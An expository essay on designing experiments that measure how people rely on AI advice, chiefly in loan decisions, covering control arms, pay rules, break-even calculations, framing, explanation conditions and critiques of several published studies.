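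The best protection against anchoring on a first answer is a separate group that judges the same loans without advice. If 40% of that group reject a certain borrower, and 70% reject her in a one-stage arm where the AI recommends rejection, the recommendation raised rejections by 30 percentage points. This comparison can't identify which participants changed their minds. Comparing people who switch with people who don't therefore requires the two-stage design, which also allows the software to respond to the first answer. One arm of *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), an experiment on bail cases, displayed the algorithm's risk assessment only when it was more accurate than the participant's own prediction. This was possible because the researchers already knew the outcome of each case.

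### The AI's mistakes, and what participants know about them

Researchers can observe over-reliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong. In their study, He and colleagues fixed the number of errors by choosing the cases. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, instead drew 50 cases at random for each participant, so the AI's accuracy varied from person to person. It averaged 84% when the task was to predict someone's income and 69% when it was to predict reoffending. Random draws show people the AI as it normally performs, but they produce few errors when the AI is good, and some participants see fewer errors than others.

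Participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues had ten practice cases and learned after every choice whether they had been right. They followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones, but only 14 of the 200 who saw its predictions were more accurate than the AI.

Choosing the cases by hand makes it harder to tell participants how accurate the AI is. Suppose a model is correct on 85% of past loans, and the researcher picks ten on which it is correct on seven. Telling participants that the AI is "85% accurate" would mislead them about the task, even though it is true of the model overall. The researcher can honestly quote either the accuracy for these ten loans or no accuracy at all. If no accuracy is given, participants bring their own guesses about how good AI is, and the researcher can't call someone over-reliant for trusting a model whose quality they had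 no way of knowing. Nizri and colleagues cite earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people saw for themselves, affected trust much more than the confidence attached to each prediction.

Participants can also learn the AI's quality from feedback, though real loan officers wait a long time for it. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw each loan's outcome straight after their estimate scored 0.779, worse than those who saw the same predictions without feedback. After the first outcome, they became 2.8 times as likely to answer "0%". They seem to have thought the task was to guess whether each borrower would default, rather than to estimate the risk.

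One way around this is to give feedback only in a practice round. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, asked people to predict pupils' grades. In the first 30 cases, participants answered and were then shown the AI's prediction and the correct grade. In the next 30, the test cases, they answered, saw the AI's prediction and revised their answer, but weren't shown the correct grade. Revising significantly reduced errors for participants who had a good AI, but not for those who had a poor one.

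Reliance may drift even without feedback. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour as people gain experience of the algorithm. Early mistakes can make people sceptical of later advice, for example, while a run of good advice can make them careless. The authors split the effect of advice on the quality of decisions at any point in the sequence into two parts:

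full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect of advice on a given loan is the difference between seeing advice for the first time on that loan and never seeing it. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having had advice on all the earlier loans. In a 20-loan experiment, a researcher could measure both at loan 11 by giving one group advice from the start, a second group advice from loan 11 onwards, and a third group none. If everyone has advice from the first loan, the researcher can at least shuffle the order of the loans for each participant, as He and colleagues did, so that the AI's mistakes don't always come early or late.

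The designer must also decide whether to give participants any information that the AI lacks. Green and Chen's participants saw exactly the seven loan features that the model used. They could improve on the model only by interpreting the same facts better, which is hard for a layperson when the model was fitted to many thousands of loans. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a paper on small-business lending, points out that many lenders still rely on loan officers for borrowers about whom soft information matters, meaning circumstances and impressions that don't fit into a database. If an experiment leaves out such information, participants' poor overrides are weak evidence that loan officers override badly. A researcher can add a note to a few files, for example one explaining that a recent job change was a promotion, and then check whether participants override more often when the note gives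 them a reason to.

### One decision or twenty

Suppose a researcher has 20 past loans, of which 16 were repaid and 4 defaulted. The AI recommends rejecting five borrowers, three who defaulted and two who repaid, and approving the other fifteen, one of whom defaulted. It is therefore right about 17 loans, or 85%. (Approving everybody would be right about 16.)

A participant who accepts every recommendation without reading the file gets 17 of the 20 loans right. One who reads carefully, catches two of the AI's three mistakes and never overrides good advice gets 19 right.

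If two participants each judge one loan drawn at random, the first has an 85% chance of being right and the second, who is more careful, has a 95% chance. A researcher who initially thinks a participant is equally likely to be either type should raise the probability of the careful type from 50% to only 53% after seeing one correct decision. The increase is small because the AI's recommendation is right in 17 cases out of 20, and in those cases both participants press the same button.

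A single override is no more informative. Two of the five borrowers the AI would reject repaid, so a participant who approves one of the five at random has a 40% chance of being right.

Having twenty decisions makes it much easier to tell skill from luck. Someone who overrides the AI on two loans picked at random would catch two of its three mistakes only 1.6% of the time, so the careful participant's record is hard to attribute to luck. But the same random picker has a 28% chance of catching at least one mistake, so a participant who catches one and misses two has shown very little evidence of skill. Researchers who want to judge individual participants need more loans or a less accurate AI.

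Survey experiments need only one decision per person if they only compare treatment arms. Chance variation averages out over hundreds of participants, so Chan could use a single lending decision from each to estimate how much an explanation changed the override rate. His data can't show whether participants can tell a good prediction from a bad one, because the AI's predictions for the two borrowers were the same for every participant.

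## Setting the payoffs and describing them to participants

Whether a participant should override the AI depends on how much each kind of mistake costs them, which the experiment's pay rule determines. Following the AI's advice on the same loan can therefore be over-reliance under one pay rule and good judgement under another.

### The break-even repayment probability

Suppose a repaid loan earns the participant g, a default costs l and a rejection pays nothing. If the borrower repays with probability q, approving the loan earns on average

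q × g − (1 − q) × l

Rejecting earns zero, so approving is better when this amount is positive. Rearranging gives

q > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of repayment. In the $9,000 example from the first section, g was $900 and l was $5,100, so the break-even probability is 85%, which is equivalent to the 15% cutoff for default risk.

Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers will repay and 20 will default. The AI recommends rejecting, or "flags", 70% of the defaulters (14 people) and 20% of the repayers (16 people). Of the 30 flagged borrowers, 16 (53%) will repay, compared with 64 (91%) of the 70 others. For now, we assume that participants know these rates and learn nothing more from the borrower's file.

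If participants earn 10 cents per correct classification, they earn 5.3 cents on average by approving a flagged borrower and 4.7 cents by rejecting one, so they should override the flag. If they instead earn 10 cents for each approved loan that is repaid and lose 40 cents for each default, the break-even probability of repayment is 40/50, or 80%. Approving a flagged borrower then loses them 13.3 cents on average, so they should accept the flag. Whether following the flag counts as "over-reliance" therefore depends on the pay rule, which researchers need to report.

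Accuracy pay also makes this AI useless to anyone who can't learn more from the file. Flagged and unflagged borrowers are both more likely than not to repay, so approving everybody is the best policy and earns $8.00 over the 100 loans, compared with $7.80 for following every recommendation. Under the lender-aligned rule, approving everybody earns nothing and following the AI earns $4.00. The recommendation is useful only if the break-even probability lies between the two repayment rates, 53% and 91%. With a 10-cent reward, any fine from about 12 cents to a little over a dollar puts it in that range.

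### Whether the money is enough to motivate care

Under accuracy pay, the better choice on a flagged loan pays only 0.67 cents more than the worse one. A participant who sees 20 loans, six of them flagged, gains 4 cents by getting all six choices right. Someone who could earn $12 an hour on other tasks gives up nearly 7 cents by spending 20 seconds on one file. If participants in this arm accept flags they should override, they may trust the AI too much, or they may have sensibly decided that the extra pay doesn't justify the time.

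The lender-aligned rule doesn't necessarily reward reading the file, even though its gap between the two choices is much larger, at 13.3 cents. Suppose a careful reading correctly identifies 70% of the repayers and 70% of the defaulters among flagged borrowers. Under accuracy pay, this raises average earnings on a flagged loan from 5.3 to 7 cents. Under lender-aligned pay, careful reading adds nothing, because the flagged borrowers who look good still repay only 73% of the time. The break-even rate is 80%, so the participant should reject all flagged borrowers anyway.

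Before running the study, researchers should work out how much a participant would earn by reading the files carefully, by accepting every recommendation, and by approving every loan. If careful reading would earn about the same as either shortcut, they can add more informative files, pick borrowers on whom the AI errs more often, or increase the amounts at stake.

### Ways of paying participants

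The table applies five pay rules to the flagged borrower above.

| Pay rule | Break-even repayment probability | Better choice | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | None | Neither | 0 |
| 10 cents per correct decision | 50% | Approve (override) | 0.7 cents |
| 5 cents per correct decision, 2-cent fine per wrong one | 50% | Approve (override) | 0.5 cents |
| 10 cents per repaid loan, no fine | 0% | Approve (override) | 5.3 cents |
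| 10 cents per repaid loan, 40-cent fine per default | 80% | Reject (accept) | 13.3 cents |

Fixed pay gives participants no financial reason to prefer either decision, so Chan's neutral arm is a useful comparison. But fixed pay gives them a reason to hurry, since they earn more per hour by finishing sooner.

In the studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, researchers who offered a bonus most often tied it to performance, which they most often measured by accuracy. One study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. This penalty raises the stakes but leaves the break-even at 50%, because it is the same for both kinds of mistake. Another study paid a $5.00 bonus to anyone with more than 65% accuracy. With the 100 borrowers above, a participant would expect to pass that threshold by approving everybody.

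Lender-aligned pay, which rewards participants for repaid loans and fines them for defaults, reflects the fact that a default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer. Without the fine, participants have a financial incentive to approve anyone with any chance of repaying.

A researcher can't collect a 40-cent fine from a participant who has earned nothing, and if the bonus stops at zero, participants with no bonus left have nothing to lose by approving bad loans. A starting balance solves this, but it has to be $8.00 per participant to cover the worst case over 20 loans.

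Attitudes to risk also matter more under this rule. Participants risk losing money only when they approve a loan, so a cautious participant will accept the AI's flags and also override some of its approvals. Approving an unflagged borrower earns 5.7 cents on average, but someone who minds losing a cent about 2.7 times as much as they enjoy gaining one would reject that borrower even if they believed the AI completely.

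A scoring rule pays participants for stating a probability. A common one is the Brier or quadratic score, the squared-error rule that Green and Chen used for their default-risk estimates. If a perfect answer earns $1 and a participant believes the borrower will repay with probability q, stating r instead of q lowers their average payment by (r − q)² dollars. Participants therefore earn the most on average by stating what they believe, but misstating it by 10 percentage points costs them an average of only one cent. Risk-averse participants may also give answers closer to 50%, since stating exactly 50% guarantees them 75 cents. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, addresses the problem of risk aversion by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

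A scoring rule measures beliefs, so a researcher studying lending decisions also needs participants' choices to accept or override the AI's advice. Having both can help explain an override. If a loan breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and a participant approves a flagged borrower after estimating that chance at 55%, disbelief in the AI doesn't explain the override, because the participant's own estimate was also below break-even.

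Researchers can also pay for only one decision, chosen at random. In one study in the review by Kaur and colleagues, participants earned $1 if their final prediction on the chosen task was correct. Paying $2 for one loan out of 20 gives the same average reward per decision as paying 10 cents for each, so for the same budget, it gives participants who consider only their average earnings no more reason to be careful. Its advantage is that participants can't offset one decision against another, for instance by gambling on the last few loans to recover earlier losses. Kaur and colleagues advise caution with bonuses that involve luck, because they may discourage the best performers.

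### Higher stakes can raise or lower reliance

A simple model shows how effort enters the decision. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the person should accept when

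P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 2 cents. Avoiding that effort is then worth 20 percentage points of accuracy, so a participant who would be right 80% of the time alone does just as well by accepting advice from an AI that is right 60% of the time. Under the model, this is over-reliance because it lowers accuracy, although the participant could not do better given the pay and the effort. Raising the reward to $1 cuts the 20-point gap to 2 points.

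Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea earlier with mazes, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked participants which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In the standard version, participants received $4 for 20 minutes' work and no bonus. In the fourth study, with 114 participants, the researchers varied the payment for a correct answer. As the payment rose, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions.

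Mazes are unusually well suited to producing this result. Anyone willing to trace the path can find out for certain whether the AI is wrong, so extra effort reliably improves accuracy. In a loan task, a participant can study a borrower's file for ten minutes and still not know whether the borrower will repay.

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to that situation in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (*Management Science*). Participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from their listings. Those who received advice made a first estimate, saw the estimate of an algorithm fitted to real Vienna listings, and then gave a final estimate. The experiment had 1,489 participants and nine arms, which combined three pay schemes with three advice conditions. Pay was fixed, rose with the participant's own performance, or depended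 on a tournament against others. Participants received no advice, advice from an AI, or advice from an AI that they were told also drew on five human experts.

Greiner and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between their first estimate and the algorithm's that participants close. Someone who starts at 80, sees advice of 120 and ends at 100 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The study found that performance pay and tournaments both increased reliance compared with fixed pay, and that participants also worked longer. With ordinary AI advice, performance pay raised the weight by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on later ones. The tournament effect was smaller, at 0.05 on the first apartment (too small to distinguish from chance) and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards.

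Performance pay made participants spend 15 seconds longer on the first apartment but only three seconds longer on each of the last five. They spent nearly all of the extra time on their initial estimates, before they saw the advice, yet they gave those estimates less weight.

Moving towards the algorithm's estimate was sensible because, in the ordinary AI arms, the combination that best predicted the true price gave that estimate about 16 times the weight of the participant's. But the incentives mostly did not significantly reduce the error of final estimates. Participants varied widely in how accurate their first estimates were and how far they moved, which may have hidden a modest improvement. When the researchers recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in an arm had given the advice that arm's average weight, performance pay did reduce the error.

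*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract for the same experiment by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites older studies that found the reverse. In Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), financial incentives weakened the benefits of an algorithm, and participants seemed to respond to the money by putting in unproductive effort of their own.

These findings are compatible if money leads people to do whatever they think will earn it, which meant checking the AI in the maze and deferring to an algorithm that knew more about apartment prices in Vienna. Participants in the older studies apparently thought that trying harder would earn them more, and were wrong. A loan task should therefore give results closer to the Vienna experiment's if participants see only a few facts that the model has already used, and closer to the maze's if the files contain useful notes. Nobody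 has shown this for loans, and small payments may have little effect. Kaur and colleagues mention a study in which the amount at stake, over the limited range tested, did not affect laypeople's trust in a model.

### Paying for independent judgement

A researcher can pay participants extra for thinking instead of raising all the stakes. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for a correct answer that a person works out without the AI. In their model, the bonus exactly offsets the effort when θ = λ/P_H, where λ is the effort's value in money and P_H is the person's chance of being right. If the effort is worth 2 cents and the chance is 80%, the bonus should be 2.5 cents.

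The experiment had 180 US participants from Prolific, 60 in each of three arms. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. When they chose to classify it themselves, the next screen listed the 16 categories and no longer showed the AI's answer.

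Participants in every arm received a £1 base payment and could earn a bonus of up to £1.80. In the dynamic arm, they could earn the bonus only on images for which the AI had low confidence, which were half of the 30.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving correctly | None | 3p on every image | 6p on low-confidence images |
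| Accepted without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues define reliance as accepting an answer without trying to solve the image. Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance by this measure. In the dynamic arm, participants accepted 10% of the answers on images that carried a bonus and 45% on images that didn't, so they were clearly responding to the money.

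The fall is smaller when measured by how often the final answer matched the AI's, as in the rest of this account. Many participants in the static arm pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer. Some said they did it for the bonus, though others may have looked at the image properly and agreed. Adding these cases to the accepted answers reduces the fall in the static arm from the 38 percentage points in the table to less than 10. This problem would be worse in a loan task with only two possible answers, because independent decisions and copied ones would match even more often.

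The effects on accuracy are much less certain. The paper reports the two overall differences as highly significant, yet each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per arm, that would ordinarily produce a t-statistic of about 0.5, well within chance, but the reported values are around 5 and 6. The researchers weighted participants by the precision of their data, which may have made the sample look far larger than it was. The drop in acceptance is large enough to be significant in an ordinary test.

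The same doubt applies to the result that matters most for the theory. On images that people classify better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% in the baseline arm to 57.3% with the dynamic bonus. That gain would be useful if it's real, but it is a quarter of a standard deviation, so it too would not be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people.

The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person in the baseline arm, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic one. An employer with a queue of applications might reasonably prefer the baseline to the dynamic bonus.

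A researcher could pay participants extra for correct decisions on loans where the AI is wrong. Kaur and colleagues considered a bonus like this for a study of trip planning but decided against it, because they wanted to measure how people rely on an AI without being paid to rely on it well. The bonus also changes which decision earns more on average. If a correct override earns 15 cents and any other correct decision earns 10, the chance of repayment at which approving a flagged borrower breaks even falls from 50% to 40%. The bonus makes sense for testing a remedy for over-reliance, but it distorts an estimate of how much people over-rely without one.

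### Changing the payoff or only its description

The word "framing" in the title of the Vienna experiment refers to how the algorithm was described. The pay schemes changed what participants could actually earn. Telling participants that the advice included human expertise led them to give it more weight, mainly under fixed pay, with almost no effect under performance pay. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people rated the credibility of such advice at about 6 out of 10, regardless of how the human and machine estimates were combined.

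Payoff framing keeps the earnings the same and changes only the wording. Take the lender-aligned rule with a starting balance of 40 cents for each loan. A researcher can describe it in either of these ways:

- "You start with 40 cents. If you approve and the borrower repays, you gain 10 cents. If you approve and the borrower defaults, you lose 40 cents."
- "Rejecting pays 40 cents. Approving pays 50 cents if the borrower repays and nothing if the borrower defaults."

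Both versions leave the participant with 40 cents after a rejection, 50 cents after a repayment and nothing after a default, so in both the break-even chance of repayment is 80%. But the first version mentions a loss. Kaur and colleagues point to prospect theory, which holds that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so participants may approve fewer loans when they read the first version. Because the payoffs are the same, the wording would be the cause of that difference.

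Comparing accuracy pay with lender-aligned pay that mentions a loss can't isolate the effect of the payoff, because the lender-aligned group has a different break-even point and has also read about losing money. Adding an arm with the same lender-aligned pay, described only as gains, helps separate these effects. The difference between the two lender-aligned arms is then the effect of the wording, and the difference between the gains-only arm and accuracy pay is closer to the effect of the payoff itself. Chan's neutral and lender-aligned bonuses pay differently, so the gap between those groups isn't purely a framing effect.

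Participants respond to the payment rule they are told, even if the researcher uses a different one. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough 50% of participants and then paid it to everyone. Participants thought they were competing for a bonus that was in fact guaranteed. The words "at least" make the promise literally true, but many economists would probably still object to it.

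The instructions can also state the break-even directly, for example "You will earn more on average by approving if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 80%." This spares participants some arithmetic that most of them would probably get wrong. Researchers can then learn more from an override about what the participant believes or values. However, the sentence encourages people to think in probabilities, which they might not otherwise do, and real loan officers may not get such a reminder. If researchers want to study the reminder's effect, they should test it in a separate arm.

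### What to report about the incentives

Only 5 of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how the researchers had described the incentives to participants, and 8 didn't mention incentives. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb and gave no reason for them.

Kaur and colleagues offer a reporting template in which researchers state what the incentives were for, the base payment and the reason for its size, the maximum bonus, and how they measured performance and converted it into money. They should also report the average and median amounts participants received. The framework behind the template includes a recommendation to ask participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them. If accuracy is disappointing and participants say the bonus wasn't worth the trouble, researchers should take that into account when interpreting the result.

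A paper on a loan experiment should also report the exact wording of the pay rule and the payoff for each outcome, including rejecting someone who would have repaid. With the share of borrowers who repay and the AI's error rates, readers can calculate the break-even and check which recommendations participants should have overridden. The paper should also give the earnings from following every AI recommendation and from approving everybody. For 20 loans under the 40-cent starting balance, approving everybody or rejecting everybody earns $8.00 on average, and following the AI earns $8.80. Describing that scheme only as "a bonus of up to $10" would make it sound far more demanding than it is.

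## Hiding the reasons: which conditions to compare

To learn how hiding an AI's reasons affects people, a researcher needs two arms that differ only in what participants can see of those reasons. An arm with hidden reasons, on its own, shows only how people respond to the study's particular advice, loans and pay rule. Suppose 80% of participants in that arm accept the AI's recommendations. Hiding the reasons made people more sceptical if 90% accept the same advice when it comes with an explanation, but less sceptical if only 70% do.

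### What each comparison can show

| Arms to compare | Question |
|---|---|
| No AI; recommendation only | Does opaque advice change decisions, and does it improve them? |
| Recommendation only; compulsory explanation | What does showing the reasons do to reliance? |
| Recommendation only; uninformative explanation | Does the mere presence of an explanation change reliance? |
| Uninformative explanation; real explanation of the same length | Does the content of the explanation matter? |
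| Recommendation only; optional explanation | What happens when people can look if they want to? |

Researchers often leave out the arm without AI, so they can't tell whether the advice helps. Suppose participants judge 62% of loans correctly when the AI's reasons are hidden and 65% when they are shown. If people working alone judge 68% correctly, the lender would do better without the AI, even though showing its reasons improves accuracy.

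A compulsory explanation guarantees only that the reasons appeared on the screen. Some participants will click past them, so the comparison with the opaque arm measures the effect of showing an explanation, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading one. What participants in the opaque arm know also matters. Someone who learns that the bank has the reasons but won't reveal them may become suspicious, while someone who never hears about reasons may not think of them. Both designs hide the reasons, so a paper should state which one it used.

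The uninformative explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. An explanation might raise reliance because participants understand the model better, or because a screen full of analysis makes the AI look competent. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Lai and Tan that points to the second reason. Participants in that experiment followed the AI significantly more often when it came with explanations, even ones with random content.

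Random content has a drawback in an economics experiment, because it deceives participants by presenting made-up feature weights as the model's reasons. A true but general text, like the vague description of a neural network in Chan's main experiment, avoids this. But his other two explanations add SHAP values to that description, so they are longer as well as more informative. The version with financial SHAP values and the version that also covers race and gender are better matched, since both contain a description and a set of SHAP values.

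### Who opens an optional explanation

Optional explanations are closer to office work, where an employee can usually choose whether to click for more detail. But researchers may be tempted to compare the people who clicked with the people who didn't, and that comparison can show a large difference even when the explanation has no effect.

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 participants, 400 distrust the AI and 600 trust it. The distrustful participants override its advice 40% of the time and the trusting ones 10%, whether or not they read the explanation. Seventy percent of the distrustful participants open the explanation, compared with 20% of the trusting ones. The 400 people who open it are therefore 280 distrustful and 120 trusting participants, who produce 124 overrides, a rate of 31%. The 600 who skip it produce 96 overrides, or 16%. A researcher comparing these groups would report that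 reading the explanation nearly doubles the override rate, even though it has no effect.

A questionnaire about trust in AI can reduce this bias, but only as far as the answers capture what made people click. It is safer to compare whole arms, including the people in the optional arm who never looked at the reasons.

With three arms, the researcher can estimate the effect separately for people who would choose to open the explanation and people who wouldn't. Suppose the override rate is 22% when nobody can see the explanation, 27% when it is optional and 30% when it is compulsory, and 40% of participants in the optional arm open it. Those people must account for the whole 5-point rise over the first arm, so the explanation raised their override rate by 5/0.4, or 12.5 points. In the compulsory arm, the same kind of people again contribute 5 points of the 8-point rise. The other 3 points come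 from the 60% who would have skipped the explanation, so it raised their override rate by 3/0.6, or 5 points. In this example, the explanation has less effect on the people who wouldn't have chosen to open it.

The calculation assumes that offering the choice doesn't itself affect the loan decision, and that people who would open the explanation react the same way when they have no choice. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies the chance variation as well as the effect, so measuring with equal precision takes about six times as many participants for the effect on people who open the explanation as for the effect of a compulsory one. Chan's main experiment has all three arms.

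The same problem arises when everybody sees some explanation but can choose which one. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could ask how a particular feature affects creditworthiness in general, or which features mattered most for the current applicant. Participants who asked the second question may have been more engaged from the start, so a difference in their decisions wouldn't show that the answer had helped.

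### Loan experiments with and without reasons

Jakubik and colleagues ran a small early test with past Lending Club loans. They randomly assigned 121 people from Prolific to three groups. The first saw only a recommendation to lend or not. The second also saw the predicted financial outcome of each option, and the third saw feature importance scores. After three practice loans with feedback, participants judged 12 loans, each described by six facts, and earned 4 cents per correct decision. The AI was right about eight loans. Of its four mistakes, two were recommendations to lend and two were to refuse.

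Participants accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no reasons, 62.5% with feature scores and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The difference between 62.0% and 70.9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Overall accuracy was about 66% in every condition, and a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 66.7%.

The feature scores showed how much each feature contributed to the model's fit over all loans, so they were the same for every applicant and did not indicate whether, say, a particular borrower's income had helped or hurt. Participants who saw them still didn't know why the AI had rejected that borrower's loan. The near-identical results for feature scores and no reasons are therefore not good evidence that hiding the reasons makes no difference. The feature-score arm is a better test of an uninformative explanation than of an informative one,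 and its result suggests that a chart of feature scores doesn't by itself make people defer to the AI. This evidence is weak, because with about 40 people per arm, the margin of error on the half-point difference is roughly 11 points either way.

Predicted outcomes state the AI's verdict in money but don't show which features mattered, so they are also not an explanation in the usual sense. They had an effect mostly when the AI recommended refusing a loan. When participants saw that the AI expected a loss, they accepted 80.6% of these recommendations, compared with 70.7% when they saw no figures. Jakubik and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that losses weigh more heavily than gains, but the evidence falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). A researcher who adds a dollar forecast only to the explanation arm could therefore mistake the effect of seeing a predicted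 loss for an effect of transparency.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, added an arm without AI and tested more kinds of explanation. They divided 288 participants among six arms:

- no AI
- the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy
- the same information with three similar past applications
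- the same information with SHAP values for this applicant
- the same information with an if-then rule that reproduces the verdict
- the same information with three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite verdict

Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback and then judged eight more without it, for 12 pence per correct decision. The researchers expected SHAP values to produce the most accurate decisions. They set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the result did not meet it (p = 0.035).

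That is different from finding no effect. If people got 60% of loans right to begin with, the estimate would mean a rise to about 68%, with an ordinary 95% interval for the rise of roughly 1 to 14 percentage points. More importantly for the question of hidden reasons, the study used the arm without AI as its baseline, so the estimate probably compares people who had both advice and an explanation with people who had neither. Some or all of the rise could therefore come from the advice rather than the explanation.

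In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals made participants more likely to accept correct recommendations, although participants rated them harder to understand than SHAP values. Counterfactuals may help people recognise good advice, but Cau and Spano found this effect after testing many combinations of explanation and outcome, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

The study's clearest result was that the odds of a participant agreeing with the AI were more than three times as high when it displayed high confidence. But among the eight loans the researchers had picked, the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence ones and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants had also read that the AI was 83% accurate, which was its accuracy on a larger test set, but it was right on only five of these eight loans. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the loans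 themselves, because an application that a model scores with high confidence may also look clear-cut to a person. An arm that hides the reasons but displays confidence and accuracy still gives participants other information for judging the advice, so its results may not carry over to a screen that shows only "High risk: reject".

Explanations can also help people catch one kind of AI mistake while making them worse at catching another. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested several ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions. The type it calls data-centric worked best on average. It helped participants challenge faulty logic, such as an algorithm's failure to use a relevant fact about the consumer, but made them worse at noticing that the algorithm had received incorrect data. A loan experiment that plants only logic errors will therefore make the explanation look helpful,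 while one that plants only data-entry errors could show participants doing better with the reasons hidden.

### Hiring, medicine and innovation

Several recent experiments outside lending have more statistical power or more experienced participants. They mostly test text written by a language model, which differs from a SHAP chart because it presents an argument.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience, decided whether to hire the candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, both before and after the advice. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word,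 and a third saw a long version appear the same way.

After 20 candidates, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which carried more weight than either of the other ratings in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants therefore had a good reason to override the AI on the next 20 candidates.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information as the AI | Agreement, with the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
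|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants agreed with the AI less often once they had more information than the AI had, but agreement fell less among those who saw its reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew. The agreement figures support this, but the accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Showing the reasoning had slightly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was more accurate than the participants. Participants who start at a higher level have less room to improve, so part of the difference between the gains of 18.2 and 15.0 points may be due to better early decisions rather than worse later ones.

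The brief and long versions had about the same effect on agreement, so it's unlikely that people agreed just because there was a lot of text. However, the study had no arm with an equally long text that contained no reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of seeing an AI apparently think.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people with relevant training. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, they gave 257 medical students 15 prescribing problems each. For each problem, students divided 100 percentage points among five treatments, saw advice from GPT-4o and then revised their answer. Half of the students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions on their own.

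Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations make people follow all advice more closely, though the study calls it a paradox. Weighted by how often the AI was right, the net gain is 3.3 points. Hiding the reasons would therefore have made these students less accurate on average, even though it would have protected them from some of the AI's mistakes.

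If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. That threshold counts every mistake equally, which a lender wouldn't do. At GPT-4o's accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good if each mistake they caused cost over three and a half times as much as each mistake they prevented. In the $9,000 example, a default costs the lender nearly six times as much as a missed customer, so explanations could help or hurt a bank depending on whether its model tends to approve bad loans or reject good ones.

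Khanna and colleagues argue that people treat a good explanation as a sign of a good recommendation, while a language model writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. A SHAP chart has a similar weakness, since its bars look equally precise for correct and mistaken predictions. Showing uncertainty did not help. Explanations of wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities for its top two treatments, compared with 3.1 points when it gave a single recommendation.

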